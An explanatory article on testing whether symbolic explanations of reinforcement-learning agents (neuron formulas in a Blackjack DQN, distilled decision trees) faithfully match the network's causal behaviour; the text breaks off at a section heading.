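# Faithfulness of Explanations in Reinforcement Learning: Testing Whether a Symbolic Account Matches a Network's Causal Behaviour

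## What a faithful explanation of a trained agent is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. In many modern systems a neural network selects the agent's actions, and training produces a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a strategy. Researchers therefore try to describe trained networks in symbols, such as a logical formula for when one neuron fires, or a decision tree or short program for which action the agent takes. Such a symbolic account is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network computes and what causes its actions. An unfaithful account can still fit the game, match what a good player would do and predict most of the agent's moves, even though the network computes those moves some other way.

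### States, actions and Q-values

At each step the agent receives a *state* (a description of its situation), takes an *action* and gets a number, the *reward*. The mapping from states to actions that the agent follows is its *policy*. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now until the end of the game, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

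A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the return that a network predicts for taking action a in state s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to predict these values from the screens of Atari games. The network takes in the state and outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except for some random moves during training that help it explore. This kind of network is called a *Q-network*, and their design is called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

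Between input and output sit layers of *hidden neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the total z through a cut-off called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: the output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron "fires", or is active, when z is above 0. The output layer has no cut-off, so the last step is plain addition:

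Q(s, a) = bₐ + Σᵢ wᵢₐ · max(0, zᵢ(s))

wᵢₐ is the weight from neuron i to action a, and bₐ is the action's bias. Since the agent only compares Q-values, a neuron that adds the same amount to every action's Q-value doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. With two actions, only the difference between a neuron's two weights matters.

### The Blackjack network

Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments for reinforcement learning, includes a simple version of Blackjack. The Farama Foundation's *Blackjack* page describes the rules. The player starts with two cards and sees one of the dealer's. Face cards count 10, and an ace counts 11, or 1 if counting 11 would take the hand over 21. An ace that counts 11 is called "usable". The player can hit (draw a card) or stick (stop), and loses immediately if their hand goes over 21. After the player sticks, the dealer draws until reaching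 17 or more. If the dealer goes over 21, the player wins. Otherwise, the hand closer to 21 wins. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

A state is three numbers: the player's sum, the dealer's card, and 1 if the player has a usable ace or 0 if not. For example, (20, 9, 0) is a 20 with no usable ace against a dealer's nine. The player has a decision to make in only 280 states. Without a usable ace, there are 18 possible sums and 10 dealer cards, which makes 180 states. A hand with a usable ace is worth at least 12, so it has only 10 possible sums, which adds 100 states.

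In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) trained a small DQN on this game, with three fully connected layers and 64 units in each hidden layer. They wanted to explain the second hidden layer, whose neurons connect directly to the two outputs, stick and hit. Their method starts with atomic concepts, which are yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "the player's sum is 17". A search then combines these with *and*, *or* and *not* to find a formula that fits when a neuron fires. For neuron 28, the search returned "the sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21".

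Neuron 28 has a weight of 0.371 for sticking and 0.157 for hitting. In state (20, 9, 0), Jiang and colleagues recorded a value of 2.044 for the neuron, and the agent stuck. Multiplying that value by each weight shows that the neuron added about 0.76 to the Q-value of sticking and 0.32 to that of hitting. The difference of 0.44 in favour of sticking is large for a game whose payoffs range from −1 to +1. In state (14, 9, 0), they recorded −1.030, and the agent hit. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this must be the value before ReLU was applied, and the neuron contributed nothing to either Q-value.

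### Encoding, effect and completeness

Someone who describes neuron 28 as "the neuron for hands of 17 to 21, which makes the agent stick" is making up to three claims at once:

- *Encoding*: the neuron fires in exactly those states where the sum is 17 to 21.
- *Effect*: its firing pushes the agent toward sticking.
- *Completeness*: nothing else in that layer matters to the choice.

Researchers have found the gap between encoding and effect on a large scale in language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and tested separately whether the model encodes the described concept in a neuron and whether it uses the neuron that way. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring descriptions. The neurons fired on 64% of the test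 inputs that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. These results for encoding were mediocre, and the results for effect were worse. When the researchers replaced neuron values to see whether the output changed as the descriptions implied, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks.

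Better scores for encoding would not have shown what effect the neuron has. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that almost all existing methods for scoring such descriptions use only how strongly the neuron fires on each input and whether the concept is present in that input. These scores would stay the same however the neuron's outgoing weights were changed.

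Suppose neuron 28 had a weight of 0.371 to *both* actions. It would fire in the same states as before, so the formula would fit just as well and the encoding claim would still be true. But the effect claim would be false, because the neuron would add the same amount to both Q-values (0.76 in state (20, 9, 0)) and could never change what the agent does.

If the weights were as published but the neuron fired on every hand from 12 up, the description "17 to 21" would be wrong. Yet the neuron's firing would still push the agent toward sticking, and switching it off might well change the agent's action in some states. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises this problem with studies that set neurons to zero and measure the damage. Such a study can show that a model relies on a neuron without showing that anyone has described the neuron correctly.

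Completeness is the easiest condition to fail, and it almost certainly fails here. According to its formula, neuron 6 in the same network fires on every sum except 9, 10 and 11. Its weights are 0.078 to stick and −0.189 to hit, so it pushes toward sticking, even on a hand of 7, where drawing a card cannot take the player over 21. Neuron 13, whose formula covers sums of 6 to 10, has weights of −0.811 to stick and −0.352 to hit. It lowers the Q-value of sticking more than that of hitting, and so pushes toward hitting. If both formulas hold at 7, the two neurons push in opposite directions there, and the action depends on how strongly each one fires and on the rest of the layer. In a similar, well-known example from text generation, Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that one neuron tracked whether a product review was positive, and that the network wrote positive text when they fixed the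 neuron's value at one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) classes this as a causal but incomplete model, because the neuron influences the sentiment but doesn't determine which character comes next.

A description can even be complete but otherwise false. Suppose every neuron in the layer except 28 had equal weights to stick and hit, so that only neuron 28 could affect the decision. If neuron 28 fired on hands of 12 to 16 and pushed toward hitting, the description's only true claim would be that nothing else matters.

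Jiang and colleagues write that their method faithfully reflects the network's decision-making logic, and that the neurons they list together show how the network breaks down Blackjack strategy. Their table of representative neurons lists five of the 64 in the layer. A claim about the whole network's logic requires some form of completeness, which good formulas for five neurons cannot provide.

### The same split for whole policies

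Other symbolic accounts describe the policy rather than individual neurons, for example "stick on 17 or more, otherwise hit". Here too, people conflate matching the network's actions, its return, and its reasons for acting, although an account can match the network in some of these ways but not others.

Two policies can earn similar returns while choosing different actions, or earn different returns despite choosing mostly the same actions. In blackjack, two policies that differ only where hitting and sticking are worth about the same will win about equally often. But suppose a rule copies a sensible network everywhere except on a sum of 21 without a usable ace, where the rule hits and the network sticks. They differ in only 10 of 280 states, so their actions match in 96% of states, but the rule loses every time it gets that hand because any card takes it over 21.

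An agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions, because two networks can act identically for different reasons. Suppose a tiny network, A, has biases that favour hitting and one neuron that fires on 17 or more and pushes toward sticking. Another, B, has biases that favour sticking and one neuron that fires on 16 or less and pushes toward hitting. They choose the same action in all 280 states and earn the same return, so watching them play cannot distinguish them. Yet "a neuron detects a high hand, and that makes the agent stick" is true only of A.

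Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much work on testing explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, agreement between a decision tree and a network, which many papers call fidelity, is evidence about the network's reasoning. Networks A and B are a counterexample. The distinction between predictions and reasoning also matters for *STACHE* (2025), which explains reinforcement-learning policies without access to weights and claims "100% fidelity to the agent's actual logic". The method searches for the connected region of states over which the agent's action stays the same, and for the smallest changes of state that alter the action. The search is exact, so its results are true of the policy. The claim is fair if "logic" means the map from states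 to actions, but the method provides no evidence about what happens inside the network.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Their main concern is that many papers measure plausibility and report it as faithfulness. Their simplest example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Its justifications will sound right because it was trained to produce ones that do, but nothing ties them to how the model made the decision. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

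An explanation can be correct about the task without being faithful to the network. "Stick on high hands, because another card will probably take you over 21" is sound advice about Blackjack whether or not a particular network uses that reasoning. If a network has a bad habit, such as hitting on 18 whenever the dealer shows a three, a faithful account has to include it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human-provided "right answers" out of tests of faithfulness, because an explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives a recent example, a language model that decides whether to intervene and states a reason. After reinforcement learning with an objective meant to promote faithfulness, the stated type of intervention matched the reference label more often (0.474, up from 0.378). The paper warns against reading this rise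 as evidence of more faithful reasoning. The higher score shows only that the model became better at naming the right category.

### How faithful, and over which states

Any account shorter than the network leaves something out, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strict yes-or-no test is a waste of effort because one can always find a counterexample. They propose asking instead how faithful an account is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space. For example, neuron 28's formula has a Jaccard similarity of 0.92 with the neuron's firing, meaning that both happen in 92% of the sampled states where the formula holds or the neuron fires.

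But a degree of faithfulness is only defined relative to a choice of what to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) found that measures of faithfulness for explanations that pick out important input features differ in which comparisons they make, what they count as a favourable response from the model, and how they combine the results. They proved that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

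The same choices arise in Blackjack. Suppose we describe a network as "always sticks" when it actually hits on 21 without a usable ace and sticks in every other state. The description matches the network's action in 96% of all 280 states. It matches in 100% of the states the network meets in its own games, because two cards make 21 only with an ace, and an agent that sticks on its first two cards never holds a third. It scores zero if judged by its worst state. All three figures are correct, so readers would learn very little from the statement "96% faithful" alone.

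The choice of intervention matters in the same way. A description can pass a test that sets neuron 28 to zero and fail one that gives the neuron the value it takes on another hand, or the reverse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in robot policies that write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can judge *behavioural* faithfulness from the written reasoning and the actions. *Mechanistic* faithfulness requires that the written steps mediate the action, which only controlled interventions can verify.

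### What reinforcement learning adds

An agent's actions determine much of the data it is tested on, whereas an image classifier's test photographs stay the same whatever it answers. Mnih and colleagues noted that this affects training: if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate what the network learns from next. The same problem arises when testing an explanation. Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 states for a card game with only 280, so most states must appear many times. If the sample comes from play, the score depends mostly on the hands the agent often reaches and very little on those it rarely reaches.

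Errors also affect later states. If a symbolic policy replaces the network and hits on 17 where the network would stick, the game continues instead of ending, and it enters a state the network would not have reached from there. Blackjack hands last only a few moves, which limits this effect. In a longer task, a rule that matches the network's action 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of following the network's path for 100 steps, if its errors are independent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

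Finally, reward provides little information about individual decisions. In Blackjack, it arrives at the end of the hand and does not show which decision was good. Reinforcement learning tasks therefore usually lack a list of correct actions to check an explanation against, although Blackjack is small enough that an optimal policy can be computed. Researchers have had to use other kinds of evidence, and these test different claims.

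| Evidence | What the researcher does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Formula matching | Compares the states where a formula holds with those where the neuron fires | Encoding |
| Action agreement | Counts the states in which a symbolic policy and the network choose the same action | Same actions |
| Known answers | Compares the account with an independent solution of the task | Correctness about the task |
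| Human intuition | Asks whether the account makes sense to people | Plausibility |
| State intervention | Changes the input state and watches the neuron and the action | Encoding, and whether that part of the state affects the action by any route |
| Ablation | Removes a neuron's contribution by fixing its value | Effect: whether the neuron is necessary for the action |
| Interchange intervention | Gives a neuron the value it takes in a second state | Effect: whether that value is sufficient to produce the second state's action; completeness, if this works for every pair of states |

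## Matching a formula to a neuron's activations

Formula matching tests whether a neuron encodes the concept its formula describes. The method comes from work on image networks. In 2017 Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which uses photographs in which people have marked colours, materials and objects. It finds the places where a neuron is most active and names the neuron after the concept whose marked areas best overlap those places. In 2020 Mu and Andreas extended this from single concepts to logical combinations, such as "(cat or car) and white". Jiang and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning, where the inputs are states without marked concepts.

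### From states to a formula

They therefore had to write the atomic concepts themselves. This is easy in Blackjack because every feature takes only a few values. The 33 concepts consist of one for each player sum from 1 to 21, one for each of the ten dealer cards, and two for the ace (usable or not). Every state satisfies exactly three of them.

The second game, LunarLander, is harder to put into yes-or-no statements. The agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The state consists of the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The leg readings are already yes or no, but the other six features are continuous, so someone has to divide them into intervals before "the height is in interval 2" can serve as a concept.

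In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues choose the cuts from data. They collect 100,000 transitions (single steps of play) and place the cuts so that states in the same interval have a similar value, meaning a similar expected return. The usual measure of success is variance reduction:

reduction = Var(V) − Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Var(Vₖ)

V is the value, n is the number of states, and interval k contains nₖ states whose values have variance Var(Vₖ). Good cuts leave little variance inside the intervals. More cuts can always reduce it further, so the researchers used the elbow rule, increasing the number of intervals until the gain levelled off, and settled on four intervals.

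These cuts are chosen using the return, without considering the neurons' activations. If a neuron switches on partway through an interval, no formula can match it exactly, however simple its real trigger is. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron has no simple description, or only that the vocabulary lacks the terms needed to describe it.

Next, the researchers run the network on a separate sample of 10,000 states. For each neuron, they list a 1 for every state where its value before ReLU is above 0, and a 0 for every other state. They make a similar list for each formula, with a 1 wherever the formula holds. The score is the Jaccard similarity J of the two lists, which is the number of states where both have a 1 divided by the number where at least one does. Research on images calls this intersection over union. States where both lists have a 0 don't count. If a neuron fires in 6%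 of states, a formula that never holds would agree with it in 94% of states, but their Jaccard similarity would be 0.

Finally, a *beam search* looks for the formula with the highest score. It joins atomic concepts in pairs with *and* and *or*, also tries their negations, scores every result, and keeps the best ten. It then combines those ten with one another and keeps the best ten again, repeating this until formulas reach the limit of five concepts.

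Neuron 28 scored 0.92, the highest of the five Blackjack neurons in the paper's table. Neuron 13 scored 0.79, and neuron 60 scored 0.60. In LunarLander, neuron 19, whose formula concerns the legs touching the ground, scored 0.984, and neuron 41 scored 0.999.

Even a short formula can be ambiguous. The formula for neuron 60 is "no usable ace *and* sum 20 *or* sum 21 *and* dealer 10", without brackets. If *and* binds more tightly than *or*, the formula holds in 12 of the 280 states, but if the operators are applied from left to right, it holds in 3. Jiang and colleagues describe the neuron in words as covering hands of 20 or 21 without an ace against a dealer's ten, which is only 2 states.

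### How much a formula scores for nothing

Scores range from 0 to 1, but the meaning of a score depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires in a fraction p of states, and the formula is always true, such as "there is a usable ace or there isn't". The formula is true and the neuron fires in a fraction p of states, and at least one of these holds in every state, so the score is p. This uninformative formula would score 0.90 for a neuron that fires in 90% of states.

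Now take a formula that holds in a fraction q of states and has nothing to do with the neuron. Both are on in pq of the states, and at least one is on in p + q − pq, so the expected score is

J = pq / (p + q − pq).

With p = q = 0.5, an unrelated formula scores 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. With p = q = 0.9, it scores 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. For any given neuron, the score of an unrelated formula rises with q, up to p when the formula is always true. A search that finds no real pattern will therefore move toward broad formulas. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports this effect in untrained image networks, where the search returned labels such as "black or blue or grey", which apply to almost any photograph.

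Jiang and colleagues don't report firing rates, but a reader can work out limits on them for Blackjack. The overlap of two sets is never larger than the smaller set, and their union is never smaller than the larger one. So if a formula holds in a fraction q of states and scores J, the neuron's firing rate lies between J·q and q/J. The table gives these limits for four neurons, counting each of the 280 states once.

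| Neuron | Formula | Jaccard | States where the formula holds | Range for the firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 36% | 33% to 39% |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 40% | 36% to 45% |
| 13 | Sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 18% | 14% to 23% |
| 6 | Sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 89% | 79% to 89% |

An always-true formula scores the same as the neuron's firing rate, so the last column gives the baseline. The upper limit for neuron 6 comes from the search, which tries an always-true formula in its first round and would have kept it if it had scored more than 0.89. The formulas for neurons 28 and 6 score nearly the same, but an always-true formula would score at most 0.39 for neuron 28 and at least 0.79 for neuron 6. The formula for neuron 6 therefore improves on the baseline by at most 0.10.

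If neuron 6's formula is right, the neuron should be silent on exactly the sums 9, 10 and 11. Based on the same figures, the Jaccard similarity between "the sum is 9, 10 or 11" and the neuron's silence must be between about 0.35 and 0.52, which is a mediocre match. The published score of 0.89 is much higher because most of it comes from states in which the neuron fires and the formula was very likely to hold anyway.

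These figures would change somewhat if the states were sampled from actual play. Four of the thirteen card ranks count as 10, so the dealer shows 7 to 10 in 54% of hands rather than 40%, and the baseline for neuron 17 would be higher. Neuron 6's formula would still hold in 88% of opening hands.

Neuron 41's score of 0.999 could be a product of the base rate. Its formula is broad, so the neuron must fire in a large share of states too. Two unrelated conditions would reach 0.999 by chance only if each held in about 99.95% of states. But an always-true formula would score 0.999 for a neuron that is silent in just 10 of the 10,000 states. Jiang and colleagues leave out neurons that fire in 5% of states or fewer but set no upper limit, so such a neuron could be in their results. The firing rate would show whether neuron 41 almost never switches off, in which case the formula explains very little,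 or whether the formula separates its firing and silent states almost exactly, in which case it is an excellent description.

Neuron 19's score of 0.984 is stronger evidence of a match. Its formula is about legs touching the ground, so it is false for the whole descent. If at least half of the sampled states came from flight, the neuron can have fired in at most 51% of them, and a trivial formula would score far below 0.984.

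### Testing the score itself

Firing rates matter for other scores as well. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics for scoring a neuron's description could distinguish a correct description from one that is too narrow or too broad. They started with the list of inputs that contain the correct concept. In the *missing labels* test, they deleted each entry with probability one half. In the *extra labels* test, they added inputs at random until the list was about twice as long. Either change makes the description worse, so a usable metric should give it a lower score.

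A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This had to hold for real neurons in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and for simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

Jaccard similarity passed both the missing labels test and the extra labels test, as did correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. For the real neurons, Jaccard similarity fell in 93.6% of cases when labels were missing and in 99.8% when there were extra ones. Recall, the share of the neuron's firing that the description covers, failed the extra labels test completely, because broadening a description can't reduce what it covers. Precision, the share of described inputs on which the neuron fires, failed the missing labels test, because a random half of a correct list is still correct. Accuracy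 failed both tests. For a neuron that rarely fires, accuracy comes mostly from inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, and these hardly change when the labels do.

Jaccard similarity is therefore a reasonable choice, and better than several popular alternatives. But Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and the tests don't cover neurons like neuron 6. Their simulated neurons fired on between 0.01% and 49.9% of inputs. The upper limit could not have been much higher, because the testing involves doubling a list of inputs, which is impossible when the list already covers more than half of them.

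If a formula perfectly describes a neuron within that range, doubling the list cuts the Jaccard similarity from 1 to 0.5. If the neuron instead fires in 89% of states, even replacing the formula with one that is always true lowers the similarity by only 0.11.

When the description is incomplete, adding random states to it can raise the score. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this happens when the number of states where the neuron fires but the description doesn't hold, divided by the number where both are off, is larger than the current Jaccard similarity.

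A Blackjack example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a neuron fires in 240 of the 280 states, and a formula holds in 150 of those and nowhere else. The formula scores 150/240, or 0.63. There are 90 states where only the neuron is on and 40 where both are off, so the ratio is 2.25 and the condition is met. Extending the formula to a random half of the remaining 130 states adds, on average, 45 states where the neuron fires and 20 where it doesn't, which raises the score to 195/260, or 0.75. For a neuron that fires in only 14 states, the same padding would sharply lower the score.

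### Searching through billions of formulas

The reported score is also the highest the search found, so it may have missed a better formula, or the formula it found may fit by luck.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, studied the first problem in image networks. Their algorithm finds the best formula without scoring every one. It calculates the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if that score can't beat the best one so far. Where concepts overlapped, they found that beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The best formulas scored only slightly higher. Even in the worst network, the average for the affected neurons rose only from 0.039 to 0.041. But for most of the affected neurons, the best formula contained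 different concepts from the one beam search had found.

Concepts overlap in Blackjack too, since every state satisfies three at once. By La Rosa and Gilpin's way of counting, 33 concepts joined by *and*, *or* and *and not* give about 2.3 billion formulas of up to five concepts, many of them equivalent. Jiang and colleagues' beam search would score roughly 4,200 candidates. With only 280 states to check, an ordinary computer could score all 2.3 billion formulas, which would show whether beam search had missed a better one.

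The limit of five concepts may matter more than the search. Each sum is a separate concept, so a range of five sums reaches the limit, as the formulas for neurons 28 and 13 both do. Suppose neuron 13 fires on every sum from 4 to 10. No formula in this vocabulary could cover all seven sums, so the best one would leave out the two least common, 4 and 5. Among opening hands, a 10 is seven times as common as a 4. The search would then return the published formula, "the sum is 6 to 10". That formula would score 0.89 on opening hands, so leaving out those two sums can't fully explain the actual score of 0.79. Still, the formula doesn't show that neuron 13 fails to fire on a 4 or a 5.

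Raising the limit on formula length would bring back the second worry. La Rosa and colleagues note that longer formulas artificially raise the score. With no limit, a formula could list every state in which the neuron fires and score 1.

The usual protection against lucky fits is to score the chosen formula on data that the search never used, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for neuron descriptions in general. Jiang and colleagues set the intervals using transitions kept separate from the states on which they analysed neurons. But their search chooses and scores the formula on the same states, so the score is not an independent test of the formula.

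A fair test depends on the game. In Blackjack, a random split of 10,000 sampled states would put the same hands on both sides, so it would not test the formula on unseen states. A researcher could instead set aside whole groups of hands, such as every state in which the dealer shows a five, or check all 280 states, which leaves none unseen. In LunarLander, consecutive moments of one landing are nearly identical, so the split should be between whole landings. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, as La Rosa and colleagues did with images, would also show how high the method scores when the network has learned nothing.

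### Thresholds and network size

A threshold of 0 suits a ReLU network. Work on images usually uses a much higher threshold, counting only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. This difference alone means that scores from the two fields can't be compared. In La Rosa and colleagues' experiments, formulas found by Mu and Andreas's method averaged 0.08. That is sixteen times the baseline of 0.005, which is what an always-true formula would score there. Neuron 6's score of 0.89 is at most 1.13 times its own baseline.

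The activation threshold also affects which formula best matches a neuron. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula for each range. In a ReLU network, 93% of neurons got a catch-all formula in the weakest range, of the same kind found for untrained networks, but none did in the two strongest ranges. Formulas tended to be more specific for stronger activations.

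With a threshold at 0, weak and strong firing count the same, although their effects on the agent are very different. Neuron 28's push toward sticking was 0.44 at its recorded value of 2.044, but would be 0.02 at a value of 0.1. If neuron 28 fired faintly on every hand of 16, its Jaccard similarity with the formula would drop noticeably, while the agent's choices would hardly change. A formula could also score well while missing the few states in which the neuron fires most strongly.

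Correlation avoids the problem by using the activation values directly. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on neurons whose correct description they knew, correlation was best at separating right descriptions from wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.81 for Jaccard similarity (1 is perfect). They think binary scores do worse because binarizing discards information about how strongly a neuron fires.

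Jiang and colleagues found that formulas matched neurons less well in larger networks, and they chose a small one for their analysis. That is sensible for developing a method, but scores such as 0.92 therefore come from a favourable case. Larger networks may spread one concept over many neurons, so that no single neuron matches it, or their neurons may respond to conditions that five concepts can't express. The lower Jaccard similarity is consistent with both explanations.

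### Two formulas for one neuron

Jiang and colleagues' paper exists in two versions, which give different formulas for some neurons. Both appear to describe the same LunarLander network. For example, neuron 5 has the same recorded values in both, 4.00 in one state and −4.48 in another, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had trained a new network.

In the first formula, neuron 19 fires when *either* leg touches the ground, and in the second, only when *both* do. Either formula would justify calling the neuron a landing detector, but their predictions differ whenever exactly one leg is down, which is when the craft may be about to tip over.

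If both versions report their results correctly, "or" scored higher on the first set of states and "and" scored higher on the second. That could happen if neuron 19 fires in only some of the states where only one leg concept is true, and the two sets contained different mixtures of those states. Neither formula would then correctly describe the neuron's behaviour in those states. The other obvious possibility is an error in one of the versions. A change of vocabulary can't explain the difference, because the two leg concepts are the same in both versions. An unlucky search can't explain it either, because both formulas have only two concepts and the search tries every pair in its first round.

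The second version's score of 0.984 doesn't prove that the neuron fires only when both legs touch the ground. If only 1.6% of the states with any ground contact had a single leg down, "and" would score 0.984 even for a neuron that fired whenever either leg touched. When the states on which two formulas disagree are rare enough in the sample, a formula can be wrong about all of them and still score highly.

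The formulas for neurons 41 and 5 also changed, but here the vocabulary changed too. In the first version, the researchers chose the intervals by hand, with six for horizontal position and seven for height. The second version uses variance reduction to place four intervals for each continuous feature. If the network is the same, neuron 5 still computes the same thing, but some of the concepts in its first formula no longer exist. A formula found this way is the best description available in a particular vocabulary, so changing the vocabulary can change the formula even if the neuron stays the same. La Rosa and colleagues make the same point about images, where a neuron's label depends on which concepts people have marked in the photographs.

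The Blackjack vocabulary could change in the same way. If it included "the sum is at least 17" as a single concept, neuron 28's formula would need one concept instead of five. The search could use the other four for exceptions, perhaps involving the ace or the dealer's card, and might well find a formula that scores more than 0.92 and looks quite different.

Readers also need to know what each concept means. The revised paper's table of cut points puts the last cut for height at 1.37, but the text describes the top interval as heights above 0.91, so any formula containing that interval has two possible meanings.

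Even with a fixed vocabulary, the best formula may not be unique. In Blackjack, "the sum is 8" and "the sum is 8 and there is no usable ace" hold in exactly the same states, because a hand with a usable ace is worth at least 12. A reader of the longer formula might think the neuron responds to the ace, and no legal hand could show whether it does.

La Rosa and Gilpin found a similar case in photographs. Beam search produced the formula "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" for a neuron, which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The data contained no such scenes. The formula "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" had the same score without suggesting that untested exception.

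A lander can touch down on only one leg, so a researcher could test the formula for neuron 19 in states where "or" and "and" give different predictions. They could collect a few hundred such moments and record whether the neuron fires in each to find out whether "or", "and" or neither is correct.

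## Agreement between a symbolic policy and the network's actions

Even a perfect formula for one neuron isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because the action depends on the whole layer. Many researchers therefore describe the whole policy instead of individual neurons. They fit a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program to the network's choices, and check how closely this *symbolic policy* matches the network's behaviour.

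### Fitting a tree to a network's choices

The researcher lets the agent play, records each state and the action the network chose there, and gives these pairs to an ordinary learning algorithm. For decision trees, the algorithm is usually CART (Classification and Regression Trees). CART finds the yes-or-no question that best separates states with different actions, such as "is the sum at least 17?", splits the data by the answer, and repeats this on each part. In a new state, the answers to these questions lead to the end of a branch, called a leaf, which gives the tree's action.

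The usual score is *action agreement*, which many papers call fidelity:

agreement = (number of states where tree and network choose the same action) / (number of states tested)

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to networks that steer a group of drones on a grid. They trained each tree on 100,000 state-action pairs and measured agreement on another 20,000. Given the drones' raw observations (14 numbers for position, velocity and nearby objects), the trees agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. With 50 features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%. As with formulas for neurons, the score depends heavily on the vocabulary, which here is the set of features the trees can use. Some of the gain may also come from features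 that describe the messages the drones send each other, which the 14 numbers leave out.

These trees contain about 1,800 questions each. No path has more than 15, so a reader can trace a single decision, but nobody could take in the whole policy. Larger trees can also reach high agreement more easily. A Blackjack tree with a separate leaf for each of the 280 states would agree with the network everywhere, but it would only list the network's action in each state.

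### High agreement, low return, and the reverse

Action agreement doesn't measure how well the symbolic policy performs, so researchers usually report its return too. The symbolic policy and the network have *return parity* if their returns are about equal.

A symbolic policy can agree with the network in nearly every state and still earn a much lower return. In an invented example, a robot starts at the left end of a corridor of 50 squares. It gets a reward of 1 for going through a door at the right end, and the game stops after 500 steps if it hasn't done so. The network moves right on the first 49 squares and opens the door on the last. The rule "always move right" agrees with the network on 49 of the 50 squares, or 98%, but a robot following it pushes against the closed door until time runs out and gets a return of 0.

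A robot starts in the bottom left corner of an empty room of 7 by 7 squares, with the exit in the top right. The network moves the robot right until it reaches the wall and then up. A symbolic policy moves it up first and then right. Both reach the exit in 12 steps and earn the same return, but they choose the same action on only 12 of the 48 squares other than the exit.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree trained to imitate a network that balances a pole. The network can apply a force of any strength, but the tree can apply only a few fixed strengths. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive games, and its forces closely followed the network's on recorded states. But when the tree was in control, it switched rapidly between strong pushes, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The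 network made small, smooth corrections. The tree is therefore an inaccurate account of how the network balances the pole, despite its perfect success rate.

### Which states count

The comparison on recorded states missed the rapid switching because the tree's own actions lead to different states. A researcher can measure agreement on the states the network visits, on those the symbolic policy visits, or on all possible states. In the invented examples, the choice makes a large difference:

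| Symbolic policy | All states | States the network visits | States the symbolic policy visits | Return (network / symbolic policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: always move right | 98% | 98% | 10% | 1 / 0 |
| Room: up first, then right | 25% | 50% | 50% | 1 / 1 |

Agreement in the corridor is 10% because 451 of the rule's 500 steps are on the last square, the only one where its action differs from the network's.

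For a claim about what the network does in practice, it makes sense to measure agreement on the states the network visits, because counting every possible state once gives rare situations as much weight as common ones. Agreement on visited states is a poor predictor of how the symbolic policy will perform when it plays by itself. It also can't show what the network would do in unusual situations, which may be what someone wanted the explanation for.

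### How errors compound

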